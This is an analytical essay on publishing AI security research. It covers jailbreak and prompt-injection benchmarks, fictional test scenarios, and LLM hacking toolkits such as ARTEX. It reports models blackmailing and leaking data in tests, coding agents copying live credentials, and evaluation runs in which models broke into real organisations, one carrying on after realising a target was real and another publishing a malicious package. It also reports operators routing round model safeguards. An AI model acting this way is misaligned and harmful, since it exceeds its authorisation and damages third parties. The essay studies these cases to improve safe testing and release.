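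The jailbreak in the AgentHarm tests worked, and it didn't depend on the tools being fake. It was a template that Andriushchenko and two researchers outside the AgentHarm team had developed for chatbots. The AgentHarm team adapted it slightly, tuned it mostly on a single practice task, and used the same wording on every model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average score on the harmful tasks rose from 13.5% to 68.7%, and its refusals fell from 85.2% to 16.7%. On the tasks it didn't refuse, it scored 81.9%, compared with 82% on harmless versions of the tasks, so the jailbreak hadn't made it less competent. These models date from 2024, and the template may do worse now, but it had already carried over from chatbots to agents and from one company's models to another's.

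The researchers kept 132 of the 440 tasks private and ran them only on their own deployments, where the models' developers couldn't see them and train on them. Bazinska and colleagues withheld their best attacks partly for the same reason. The paper reports 264 tasks in the public test set, but *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026), which adapts AgentHarm for a different evaluation, counts 176 cases in eight categories. Two laboratories that both report AgentHarm scores may therefore not have used the same tasks.

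### Invented people: ConVerse

Fake data is most useful when the real data would be intimate. In *CONVERSE*, Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi (2025) studied what happens when a user's assistant deals with another company's agent to plan a trip, buy a home or choose insurance. They invented 12 users with emails, calendars, and medical and financial records. One of them is buying a first home, and his partner's email about it mentions their salaries and a fertility appointment. The assistant should tell the estate agency how many bedrooms the couple needs and withhold the rest. The agency's agent is hostile and gives a plausible reason for requesting more information than it needs.

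Of the 864 attacks, 611 are meant to extract private information. The other 253 are meant to get the assistant to do something its user doesn't want, such as cancelling appointments or buying expensive extras. Across seven models, the privacy attacks succeeded in up to 88% of cases and the others in up to 60%.

Inventing the users also made the scoring easier. The researchers marked the private passages in each profile in advance, so a judging model only had to check whether the assistant had revealed them to the agency. If the mailboxes had been real, someone would have had to read them all to find the private material, which would itself have invaded the users' privacy.

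Gomaa and colleagues planned to release everything, including the attacks and the logs. They argue that their attacks, unlike ready-made injection templates, are woven into a conversation, and that they knew of no deployed system closely resembling their setup. The first argument is fairly good, but mainly because swindlers could easily think of such attacks without a dataset. A dishonest estate agent's excuse for asking about a client's family plans, for example, would still work on a real client. The second argument gets weaker if companies start using agents that negotiate with one another, because the attacks will already be public and nobody can withdraw them.

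### Credentials that open nothing: SNARE

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests for accidents that need no attacker. The paper calls a coding agent "overeager" if it does something its user hasn't authorised during a harmless task. In one task, the agent has to move an old database to a new layout, in a folder that also holds the passwords for the company's live database. In the paper's example, four combinations of agent and model copied a live password into a new file.

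The passwords are fake, and each agent runs in a container, a sealed-off workspace that the researchers can discard afterwards. A program scores the run by searching for forbidden actions and comparing the files before and after. The fakes have to look real, because an agent might reasonably ignore an obvious dummy. In the printed example, the database has an invented server name under a real cloud company's domain. The password would fail, but if the container allowed outside connections, an agent that tried to connect would contact the real internet. Qu and colleagues' scoring doesn't cover effects on the network, so it could miss the attempt.

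Qu and colleagues admit that someone could repurpose their scenarios to make a deployed agent misbehave. The release includes 26 scenarios that triggered the behaviour in at least 80% of the agent and model combinations tested on them. They judge that the benefit of a public benchmark outweighs the risk, and the first safeguard they list is that the passwords in the scenarios don't work. This protects anyone who runs the benchmark, but not a company whose agent encounters a copied scenario in a folder containing real passwords.

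### A whole invented company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) used an invented company, with staff and office email, to test what a model would do if the company threatened to replace it. Some models blackmailed an executive. The experiment could not harm a real person, and the scenario contains no jailbreak or injection to copy, so publishing it is less risky than publishing an optimised attack prompt. The harder problem is inferring from a fictional scenario how models would behave in real offices.

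Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, found Anthropic's study valuable but narrow because it relied on a few handmade scenarios. They had language models invent organisations in bulk. Each scenario starts with the agent's role, a problem to solve, and a fact that might give the agent a reason to misbehave. In one, an agent at an overwhelmed hospital is slow at summarising patient records and could work faster by sending them to an outside service. Later steps add a company background, a log of recent messages and working tools. Every scenario must also include an acceptable way out, because otherwise a bad action would show only that the agent had no alternative. A model then removed duplicates and scenarios that were implausible or openly harmful, leaving 1,396 of the first 2,500.

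The 21 models that Chen and colleagues tested took the risky action in 20.9% of scenarios on average. The rate was 41.5% for leaking sensitive data but only 0.3% for blackmail. Chen and colleagues suggest that models recognise blackmail easily because safety policies define it clearly. The models and scenarios differed from those in Anthropic's earlier study, so the low blackmail rate doesn't refute that study. A carefully built scenario can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but how often it produces blackmail isn't an estimate of how often blackmail would happen at work.

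### Do models behave the same way in a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. It may also behave worse, because nothing seems to be at stake. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for signs of recognition inside six models by training simple classifiers on their internal activity. For all six, the classifier scored above 0.7 at telling test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one prompt of each kind, it would pick out the test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal activity therefore differs between the two kinds of prompt, but that difference may not affect what the models do.

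Chen and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour. In one set of runs, they told GPT-4.1 that it was working in a live system with real consequences, and in another that the scenario was fictional and only a test. It took risky actions in 21.25% of the "real" scenarios and 18.75% of the "simulated" ones. They conclude that the framing matters, but with 400 scenarios the gap is 85 cases against 75, which could be chance. A model that has been told it is being tested may also act differently from one that has inferred it.

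The amount of detail made a bigger difference. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 a short description and asked it to choose between a safe and a risky action, it chose the risky one 13.5% of the time. In the full scenario, with message logs and tools, it took the risky action 20% of the time. Testing with a short description can therefore underestimate how often a model takes risky actions in a more detailed scenario.

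Fictional scenarios can also exaggerate how often agents misbehave. SNARE's software steers its runs towards the kinds of scenario that most often bring out overeager behaviour, and adds pressure such as a false deadline. An earlier benchmark tested 12 combinations of agent and model with a fixed set of scenarios and found overeager behaviour in 9.8% of runs. SNARE found it in 22.1% of runs on the same combinations. Some of that increase probably comes from SNARE's scoring, which catches more kinds of unwanted change. The scoring also counts any extra or missing file as a fault, even one the user wouldn't have minded. Qu and colleagues therefore call their overall result, 19.5% of 10,000 runs, an elicitation rate, meaning how often their method can bring the behaviour out.

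If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, an injection that succeeds in the test still exposes a real weakness, and only the success rate is in doubt. Claims that the model is safe are far more doubtful, because the model may have behaved well because it recognised the test.

Researchers can answer this objection by attacking a real product and inventing only the victim. Zendel and colleagues put an invented tour company on a page they hosted and had Edge and Comet read it. They tested the same browsers, models and vendor filters that customers use, so the result doesn't depend on how well they imitated them. Such trials are slower, though, and they ran only 20 per browser. Hosting the page also put a working payload on the web. A careful researcher would keep such a page out of search engines and delete it afterwards, so that nobody else's assistant reads it.

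### Three real companies in a fictional exercise

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched its records of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, its models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest cases dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

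All six runs were hacking exercises in which the model had to break into an invented company's network and find a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside firm, provided the test environment. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access. The model did have access, because of a misunderstanding between the two firms.

| Model | What linked the exercise to the real world | What the model did | How it interpreted the signs |
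|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The invented company had the same name as a real website | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Recognised that the company was real, and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | An invented document mentioned a software package that didn't exist, and the model could reach the real public registry | Published a malicious package under that name, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour | Decided that it was still in a simulation |
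| An internal research model (one run) | The model couldn't reach its invented target, but could reach the open internet | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

These models mistook real companies for part of the fiction, whereas the usual worry about test recognition is that a model will recognise the fiction as fiction. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet. It then decided that the internet was fake, because it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the security certificates and because the date on the computers was in 2026. One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The model had not chosen the company as a target, but it obtained the company's credentials and used them to get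 further into its systems.

Making tests more realistic would answer part of the validity objection, but it would also make a model more likely to mistake a real target for part of the exercise. Anthropic points out that hacking exercises often contain realistic details, so a model can't infer from a convincing target that it has left the exercise. In hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents acted on the live internet. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that their actions were real, or how far they believed that they were in a fictional test.

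Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (how well their aims match what people want). It is also somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models stopped by itself, though it warns that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison. A developer has an obvious interest in both conclusions. Anthropic was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and METR would have access to all the transcripts.

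The accident also limited what Anthropic could publish. Transcripts from a wholly fictional exercise expose nobody, so the main reason to withhold them is any attack text they contain, but these transcripts described break-ins at real organisations. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, three days before publishing, and promised a lightly redacted transcript of the package attack. It withheld the others for now to protect the organisations.

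### Closing the exits

Each of the three links calls for a different precaution, and the simplest concerns names. Internet standards reserve a few endings, including .test and .invalid, that nobody can register, so an invented company's address with such an ending can't turn out to belong to a real website. But a model may recognise the ending and conclude that it's in a test. A researcher who wants a plausible name can register one herself and keep paying for it. Setting up the name only inside the test network is riskier, because if that network turns out to be open to the internet, the name may lead to someone else's website.

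Safe names would have removed the link in the Opus 4.7 runs, but they wouldn't have stopped a model from scanning thousands of other addresses. To prevent that, the test network has to block outgoing traffic by default and allow only what the researcher has listed. The block should sit outside the machine that the agent controls, so the agent can't switch it off. Most agents run on a model hosted elsewhere, so some traffic usually has to get out, but a relay can pass on requests to the model and refuse everything else. If the exercise needs a public service, such as a package registry or a mail server, the researcher can supply a private copy. With a private registry, Mythos 5 could have published its package without any real computer installing it.

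Someone also has to check that the block works. A short program on the test machine can try to reach the internet before each run and cancel the run if it succeeds. That would probably have caught Anthropic's problem, because its models got out through a path that was already open. Anthropic says that checking every path to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. If two firms share the work, they need to agree on which one does these checks.

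Anthropic also thinks the models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had stated which systems were in scope. Every test should include such an instruction because it is easy to add, but it works only if the model follows it. A blocked network doesn't depend on the model following instructions, but it can also fail. OpenAI's models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Researchers testing the most capable agents therefore also need live monitoring and a quick way to stop the run.

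Like the laboratory safeguards in Happe and Cito's audit, these precautions don't protect anyone once a stranger runs the code on a computer with an open connection. The researcher can reduce this risk by releasing the fake mailbox with its outgoing traffic already blocked. She should also replace her laboratory's address with a reserved one in every file. If the laboratory closes and its domain name lapses, whoever registers it next would receive whatever other people's tests send there.

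## Should working exploitation toolkits be released?

An exploitation toolkit is useful because its user can choose the target, whereas a test harness with its outgoing traffic blocked can attack only the invented targets that come with it. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* describes ARTEX, an open-source toolkit that appeared on GitHub in July 2026. The user enters a target and a goal, and the software splits the goal into smaller tasks for several LLM agents. The agents scan the target, look for weaknesses, try to exploit them and record what they find.

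The paragraph that Marta's researcher wrote works only on assistants that read web pages and can send mail. A paper about breaking into websites applies to more targets, but its reader still has to pick a technique, adapt it to the target and work out what went wrong when it fails. A toolkit does most of this for its user. It can also improve without any change to its code. ARTEX, for example, has no model of its own and connects to Claude, GPT, DeepSeek or another model, so releasing such a toolkit in 2026 also gives users whatever it will be able to do with the models of 2027.

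### Scanners, offensive agents and benchmarks

Microsoft's PyRIT and Nvidia's garak have a similar reputation to exploitation toolkits but are much less dangerous. These free programs test a language model by sending it many known jailbreaks, injections and other hostile prompts, then scoring the replies. Developers mostly use them on their own models before release. An outsider can use them on someone else's model, but he needs access to it, the company running it can see every prompt, and a success usually gets him only an answer the model was supposed to refuse.

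PentestGPT is a penetration testing tool that Gelei Deng and colleagues presented at USENIX Security 2024. The original version suggested the next step to a human tester, who typed the command and pasted back the result. According to ThreatCluster's *PentestGPT Launches as Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework*, the current version runs the whole test by itself, using Claude Code and Codex. PentestGPT's open-source successors include HexStrike AI, PentAGI, CAIRN and ARTEX.

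An exploit benchmark such as CVE-Bench or ExploitGym supplies targets and scoring but no agent to carry out the attacks. Its targets are copies of vulnerable programs, so downloading it doesn't give a criminal access to anyone's network. A criminal could still use it to choose the best model for their own toolkit.

### Metasploit and Cobalt Strike

In 2003, HD Moore released Metasploit, a free program with a library of working exploits. The user picks an exploit, enters the target's address and chooses what code to run there if the attack succeeds. Critics complained that it let people carry out attacks they couldn't have written themselves, much as Schneier had complained about easy-to-use exploits two years earlier. Supporters replied that a company can't be sure its defences work until someone attacks them with real exploits, and that criminals already had such code. Both security teams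 and attackers now use Metasploit routinely.

It is hard to tell how many attacks these tools made possible, because most of the figures count copies of the tools rather than attacks. Villager, a Chinese toolkit built on DeepSeek's models, was downloaded 10,000 times. The headline of ITPro's *This DeepSeek-powered pen testing tool could be a Cobalt Strike successor* attributes those downloads to hackers, but some may have come from curious engineers or from automated programs that copy public software.

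The same article also covers Cobalt Strike, a commercial penetration-testing tool that criminals run from unlicensed copies. Fortra, which owns the tool, and Microsoft pursued those copies across more than 200 malicious domains, and daily malicious use fell by 80%. Some of those criminals may have switched to other tools. But the campaign suggests that an owner can make a toolkit harder to misuse years after it has leaked, provided the owner never gave the public permission to copy it.

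### HexStrike AI: claims and evidence

Mohammad Osama released HexStrike AI on GitHub in 2025. It connects a model such as Claude or GPT to about 150 existing security tools, and its agents decide which tools to run and what to try next. Osama told the Australian outlet iTNews that attackers were starting to automate their work and that he wanted defenders to be as fast. In *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks*, iTNews reporters describe connecting HexStrike AI to Claude and using it to gather information about websites, which is much easier than breaking into them. They added that nobody had yet tested HexStrike AI independently.

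The article's headline reports abuse as a fact. The evidence was screenshots from the security company Check Point, in which people on underground forums discussed using HexStrike on newly disclosed flaws in Citrix NetScaler, a product that manages access to company networks. Check Point's Amit Weigman said attackers were already using it this way. IT-Online's *AI orchestration meets real-world zero-day exploits* (2025), which sets out Check Point's analysis, says more cautiously that the tool "has been claimed" to have become an engine for exploitation. People on such forums have reasons to exaggerate, and a screenshot of their discussion can't show whether an attack worked.

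Google, whose security staff investigate real break-ins, provided better evidence a year later in a November 2026 report, but press accounts of the report differ. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) lists HexStrike among the tools that attackers "are also running". NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* says that Google saw experiments with HexStrike, whereas someone had used CAIRN in intrusions against American aerospace targets. The scanning company Censys found HexStrike on some of the same servers as ARTEX. Attackers have therefore tried HexStrike, but none of these accounts names a victim of an attack that used it.

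### Three months of ARTEX

Criminal use of ARTEX is much better documented. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that a GitHub user called Autumn-27 released it on 26 July for authorised testing. Attackers were using it by August. On 7 October the security company CrowdStrike reported that someone had used it to breach a South Korean finance company, and the next day the tool's author took the code down and denied any involvement. By then other users had made more than 12,000 copies on GitHub.

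Ten attackers or testers set up ARTEX so carelessly that Check Point could read their databases, which included their instructions and the agents' actions. Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026) and IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) describe three of the campaigns.

| What the operator wanted | What the agents obtained | What the operator could use |
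|---|---|---|
| Certificates for signing iPhone apps, from 10 services | More than 300 certificates with passwords | 3 |
| Login data for a Chinese mobile game, from 13 trading sites | More than 190,000 sets | About 6,000, estimated from a sample |
| Cryptocurrency, starting from 292 objectives | 230 reported security findings | None |

In the first campaign, the operator mostly asked for progress updates, and two weeks of model use cost between $700 and $1,500. In the third, the agents sometimes mistook a successful reply from a server for a successful theft. The campaigns yielded little, but the people running them put in very little effort. Although the other 184,000 sets of data were useless, the owners of 6,000 game accounts were still harmed.

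State-backed groups have adopted ARTEX too. CrowdStrike says a group linked to China aimed it at more than 200 organisations in 11 days, with a person guiding the important decisions. CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine of them. Another group used ARTEX in the October attack on the IT company ConnectWise. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* says this attack gave access to more than 2,250 of ConnectWise's customers' cloud accounts, known as tenants. But according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*, Microsoft counted 2,250 tenants where the group *attempted* to sign in. The security firm Huntress saw sign-in activity at almost 1,000 tenants and successful sign-ins at more than 300.

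In the same attack, the toolkit's agents made more than 151,000 password guesses, all of which failed. They got in with stolen ConnectWise credentials, and nobody has established how the group got them. Microsoft says ARTEX introduces no new techniques, so its main contribution to the attack was speed.

### ExploitGym's 898 tasks

*ExploitGym* measures whether an agent can turn a known flaw into a working exploit, which is harder than most of what ARTEX does. Its researchers built tasks from 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, which may only crash the program. It has two hours to write an exploit that runs code without permission, and proves success by reading a secret from the target. Another agent then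 checks that the exploit used the intended flaw.

Claude Mythos Preview produced 157 working exploits (17% of the tasks) and GPT-5.5 produced 120 (13%). They read the secret on more tasks, 226 and 210, but sometimes through a different flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 produced only 15 exploits when run in Claude Code, the same program Mythos Preview used. Changing the model therefore raised the number of exploits about tenfold, although Mythos Preview also had an extra file of instructions. A toolkit's author cannot control improvements that come from a new model.

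The researchers had switched off the standard protections that make such flaws harder to exploit. When they switched them back on, 45 of Mythos Preview's exploits and 21 of GPT-5.5's still worked, compared with none of Opus 4.6's. GPT-5.5's attempts cost an average of about $35 per task, or roughly $260 per working exploit once the failures are included. That is cheap for skilled work, but each exploit targets a weakened copy of a program whose flaw already has a patch.

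Ordinary customers would have got different results, because the experiments ran under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which turn off the companies' filters for approved security research. With OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits, and the filters stopped 88% of attempts before the agent used any tools. The researchers used ordinary prompts in this test, so it doesn't show how well the filters would withstand someone determined to get past them.

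The benchmark is public and, according to GRC, a software company that covers security news, hosted on GitHub. The researchers included only flaws that already had patches. For some kernel flaws, a complete exploit was already available, and the researchers cut it down to an input that only triggers the flaw and removed exploitation details from the flaw's description. If a run reveals an unknown flaw, they will withhold the material until a patch exists or 90 days have passed. Their paper explains one of the browser exploits step by step, but that exploit fails when the normal protections are on.

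### A defence tested on ARTEX

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) used ARTEX to test a defence. Before any attack, an LLM reads a web application's source code, predicts its weak spots and plans decoys, such as fake pages and passwords. A program then monitors everyone who connects. Anyone who opens a decoy or attacks a predicted weak spot from then on sees only a copy of the site that contains no real data.

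Without the defence, ARTEX broke into 20 of 40 applications from CVE-Bench and 15 of 20 that the researchers added. With it, ARTEX broke into none of the real applications, although nine of the 40 CVE-Bench tasks had no valid run. Its exploits often still worked, but on the decoy copy. Claude Opus 4.8, attacking as a single agent, succeeded on 26 of the CVE-Bench tasks without the defence and five with it. The study doesn't show whether decoys work better than blocking the same visitors. In a real deployment, an attacker who changed their internet address might also be able to start again as a new visitor.

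Roh and colleagues plan to release the decoy system, the new tasks with their scoring code, the decoy plans, the isolated test setup and the result of each run. They are withholding the exploits they used to check the tasks and the full transcripts of the attacks, because both contain working exploit chains. They also won't redistribute ARTEX, which its author withdrew.

A company could install the defence from that release and test it against its own attacker, but it couldn't check everything in the paper. ARTEX reported a planted fake secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks, and that count depends on labels assigned in a single pass by people working with an LLM. Readers will get the labels but not the transcripts, so they can't check the labelling. Repeating the experiment exactly would also require a copy of ARTEX, which is unfortunately easy to find.

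### Arguments for release

The most common reason for releasing a toolkit is that defenders are short of people. A small company that may never be able to hire a penetration tester can still run a free toolkit. WorkOS, which makes software for developers, began testing its own systems with ARTEX in autumn 2026, after a researcher's ARTEX agent escaped from a benchmark test and broke into one of the company's internal applications. That break-in supports the case against release. A toolkit also can't supply people to repair the weaknesses it finds, so an understaffed company may end up with a longer list of them.

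Current toolkits suit defenders better than attackers in one respect. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers such tools noisy, because they try almost everything they find. Being noticed matters less to a tester who has permission than to an attacker. But the FBI says ARTEX is particularly effective against systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals and old services, where there may be nobody to notice an attack. The Centre also expects that future toolkits could be stealthier.

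Supporters of release also argue that criminals will build their own toolkits, and some have. Google found a system called exploit_agent on an exposed server. It compares versions of popular web applications from before and after a patch, identifies the flaw, writes an exploit and runs it. Google also found signs that a group linked to China was building a toolkit for espionage. But the many attackers who adopted ARTEX within three months would have had less reason to do so if they could easily build good toolkits themselves. Even Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that has broken into at least eight American telecommunications companies, now uses ARTEX. Such a skilled group would probably manage without it, though a free toolkit saves the group work and makes its attacks look like everyone else's. Less skilled users gain abilities they didn't have.

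The argument that release allows scrutiny is stronger. Roh and colleagues tested their decoys against software that real attackers use, which they could do only because someone had published it. Google has written rules for detecting ARTEX, and such rules are easier to write with access to the code. However, the rules came after the attacks had begun, and attackers can modify their copies of the toolkit to evade simple rules. Its author could also have given security companies gated access to study the toolkit instead of releasing it to everyone.

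### Arguments against release

Opponents argue that toolkits reduce the skill an attack requires. In an alert quoted in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, the FBI says that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" attack several complex targets at once. Check Point's databases partly support this. Operators who mostly asked for progress reports got into databases and cloud accounts but were much worse at making money from them, which suggests that the toolkit replaces break-in skills more fully than the other skills a criminal needs.

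ARTEX mostly finds simple weaknesses that its victims should have fixed years ago, and a supporter of release can cite this in reply. But under the harm model in the earlier section, a release makes the most difference to attackers who had almost no chance of success on their own. Companies are also slow to fix simple weaknesses, which may leave millions of other people's records exposed in the meantime.

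No one can recall a toolkit once it has been released. ARTEX's author removed it only one day after CrowdStrike's report. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* reports that by late November the company Infrawatch had nevertheless found more than 130 variants, and that the number of ARTEX servers had risen sharply after the removal. The Chinese security company ThreatBook meanwhile claimed ownership of ARTEX and began selling a version called ARTEX Pro.

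Enforcement did reduce misuse of Cobalt Strike, but Fortra could pursue unlicensed copies because it had never allowed people to make them. ARTEX was released under the AGPL, a licence that lets anyone copy, change and share the code. Its author can stop contributing, but he can't take that permission back from people who already have a copy and follow the licence's terms.

Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* reports that Censys found 1,465 ARTEX consoles open to the internet. About 650 were in two blocks of identically configured machines, and the remaining 815 or so look separate. Censys also found other software that it classes as a threat on 155 of the 1,465. Censys researcher Silas Cutler says in El Balad's *أداة اختراق تتحول لتهديد عالمي* that some installations belong to authorised testers. Nobody knows how many, so the count can't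 show whether ARTEX has mostly helped attackers or defenders.

### Delays, missing parts and approved users

Researchers can release part of a toolkit or limit who has access to it, but few of the papers in Happe and Cito's audit mentioned restricting access to their code.

Delaying release makes more sense for the individual exploits packaged with a toolkit than for the toolkit itself. A toolkit isn't tied to one flaw that users can patch, so in 90 days defenders can at most prepare detection rules and fix their worst weaknesses. Models will also have improved by then, so the toolkit may be more dangerous when it comes out than when the researcher finished it.

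Researchers can also release a toolkit without its exploits, as Roh and colleagues intend to do with their test system. Leaving out the exploits would have removed most of Metasploit's value to an unskilled attacker in 2003, but it offers less protection when the toolkit runs on an LLM, because the model can write new exploits. How much protection it offers depends on how hard the target is to exploit. Mythos Preview succeeded on 107 of ExploitGym's 520 tasks involving ordinary programs but on only 12 of the 193 involving the Linux kernel, so kernel exploits are worth withholding for longer.

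A researcher could give the toolkit only to approved users, under a licence that forbids sharing. If a copy leaked, she could enforce the licence, as Fortra did. But she would have to check applicants, and would probably approve a large bank more readily than a student, a volunteer who maintains free software or a small company abroad. The last three have the least access to professional testers, and their needs are the usual reason given for publishing the toolkit.

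### Control at the model provider

A toolkit can't do much without a model, so the company that runs the model can refuse to help even after the code has spread. OpenAI's filters blocked such requests in the ExploitGym test. One of the operators whose database Check Point read ran into Anthropic's safeguards while using Claude Opus 5.5, but he continued his campaign with a less capable, more permissive Chinese model.

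How much that matters depends on the target. The Chinese model GLM-5.1 solved only four of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, so losing access to Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 would be a serious setback for someone attacking a browser. But when Roh and colleagues ran ARTEX on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap model, it broke into half of the CVE-Bench applications, not far behind Opus 4.8. The two models ran with different software and instructions, so the comparison is rough. The result fits the FBI's finding that DeepSeek's Flash models are the most common choice on attackers' ARTEX servers, because they are cheap, capable enough and comply without visible objection with anything described as a penetration test.

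Attackers can also steal access to the better models. Amazon's decoy servers recorded ARTEX agents that searched for keys to other people's model accounts and used the stolen keys to pay for more searching. Google's investigators found thieves who ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a day. If a stolen key belongs to a customer with trusted access, the thief may get a model with its filters off, so providers need to watch what approved customers do as well as check who they are.

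Honest users find these controls harder to avoid than dishonest ones do. A commentator on the page for SANS's security training course *SEC536* calls it a huge problem when frontier models refuse people trying to protect their own networks. The commentator expects identity checks like those banks make, and a shift towards models that people can run themselves. El Balad describes ARTEX as an option for both researchers and attackers who can't get into the restricted programmes.

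Some defenders can't use an outside model even with approval, because they aren't allowed to send it details of their customers' systems. *ASC-IT launches Darkmoon for private AI pentesting* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes Darkmoon, an open-source toolkit for such cases. It replaces real addresses, names and passwords with placeholders before sending data to the model, then restores the real values on the customer's machine just before a tool runs. This keeps the customer's secrets from the model provider, but it also prevents the provider from seeing whose network the agent is attacking, which it would need to know to tell an authorized test from a crime.
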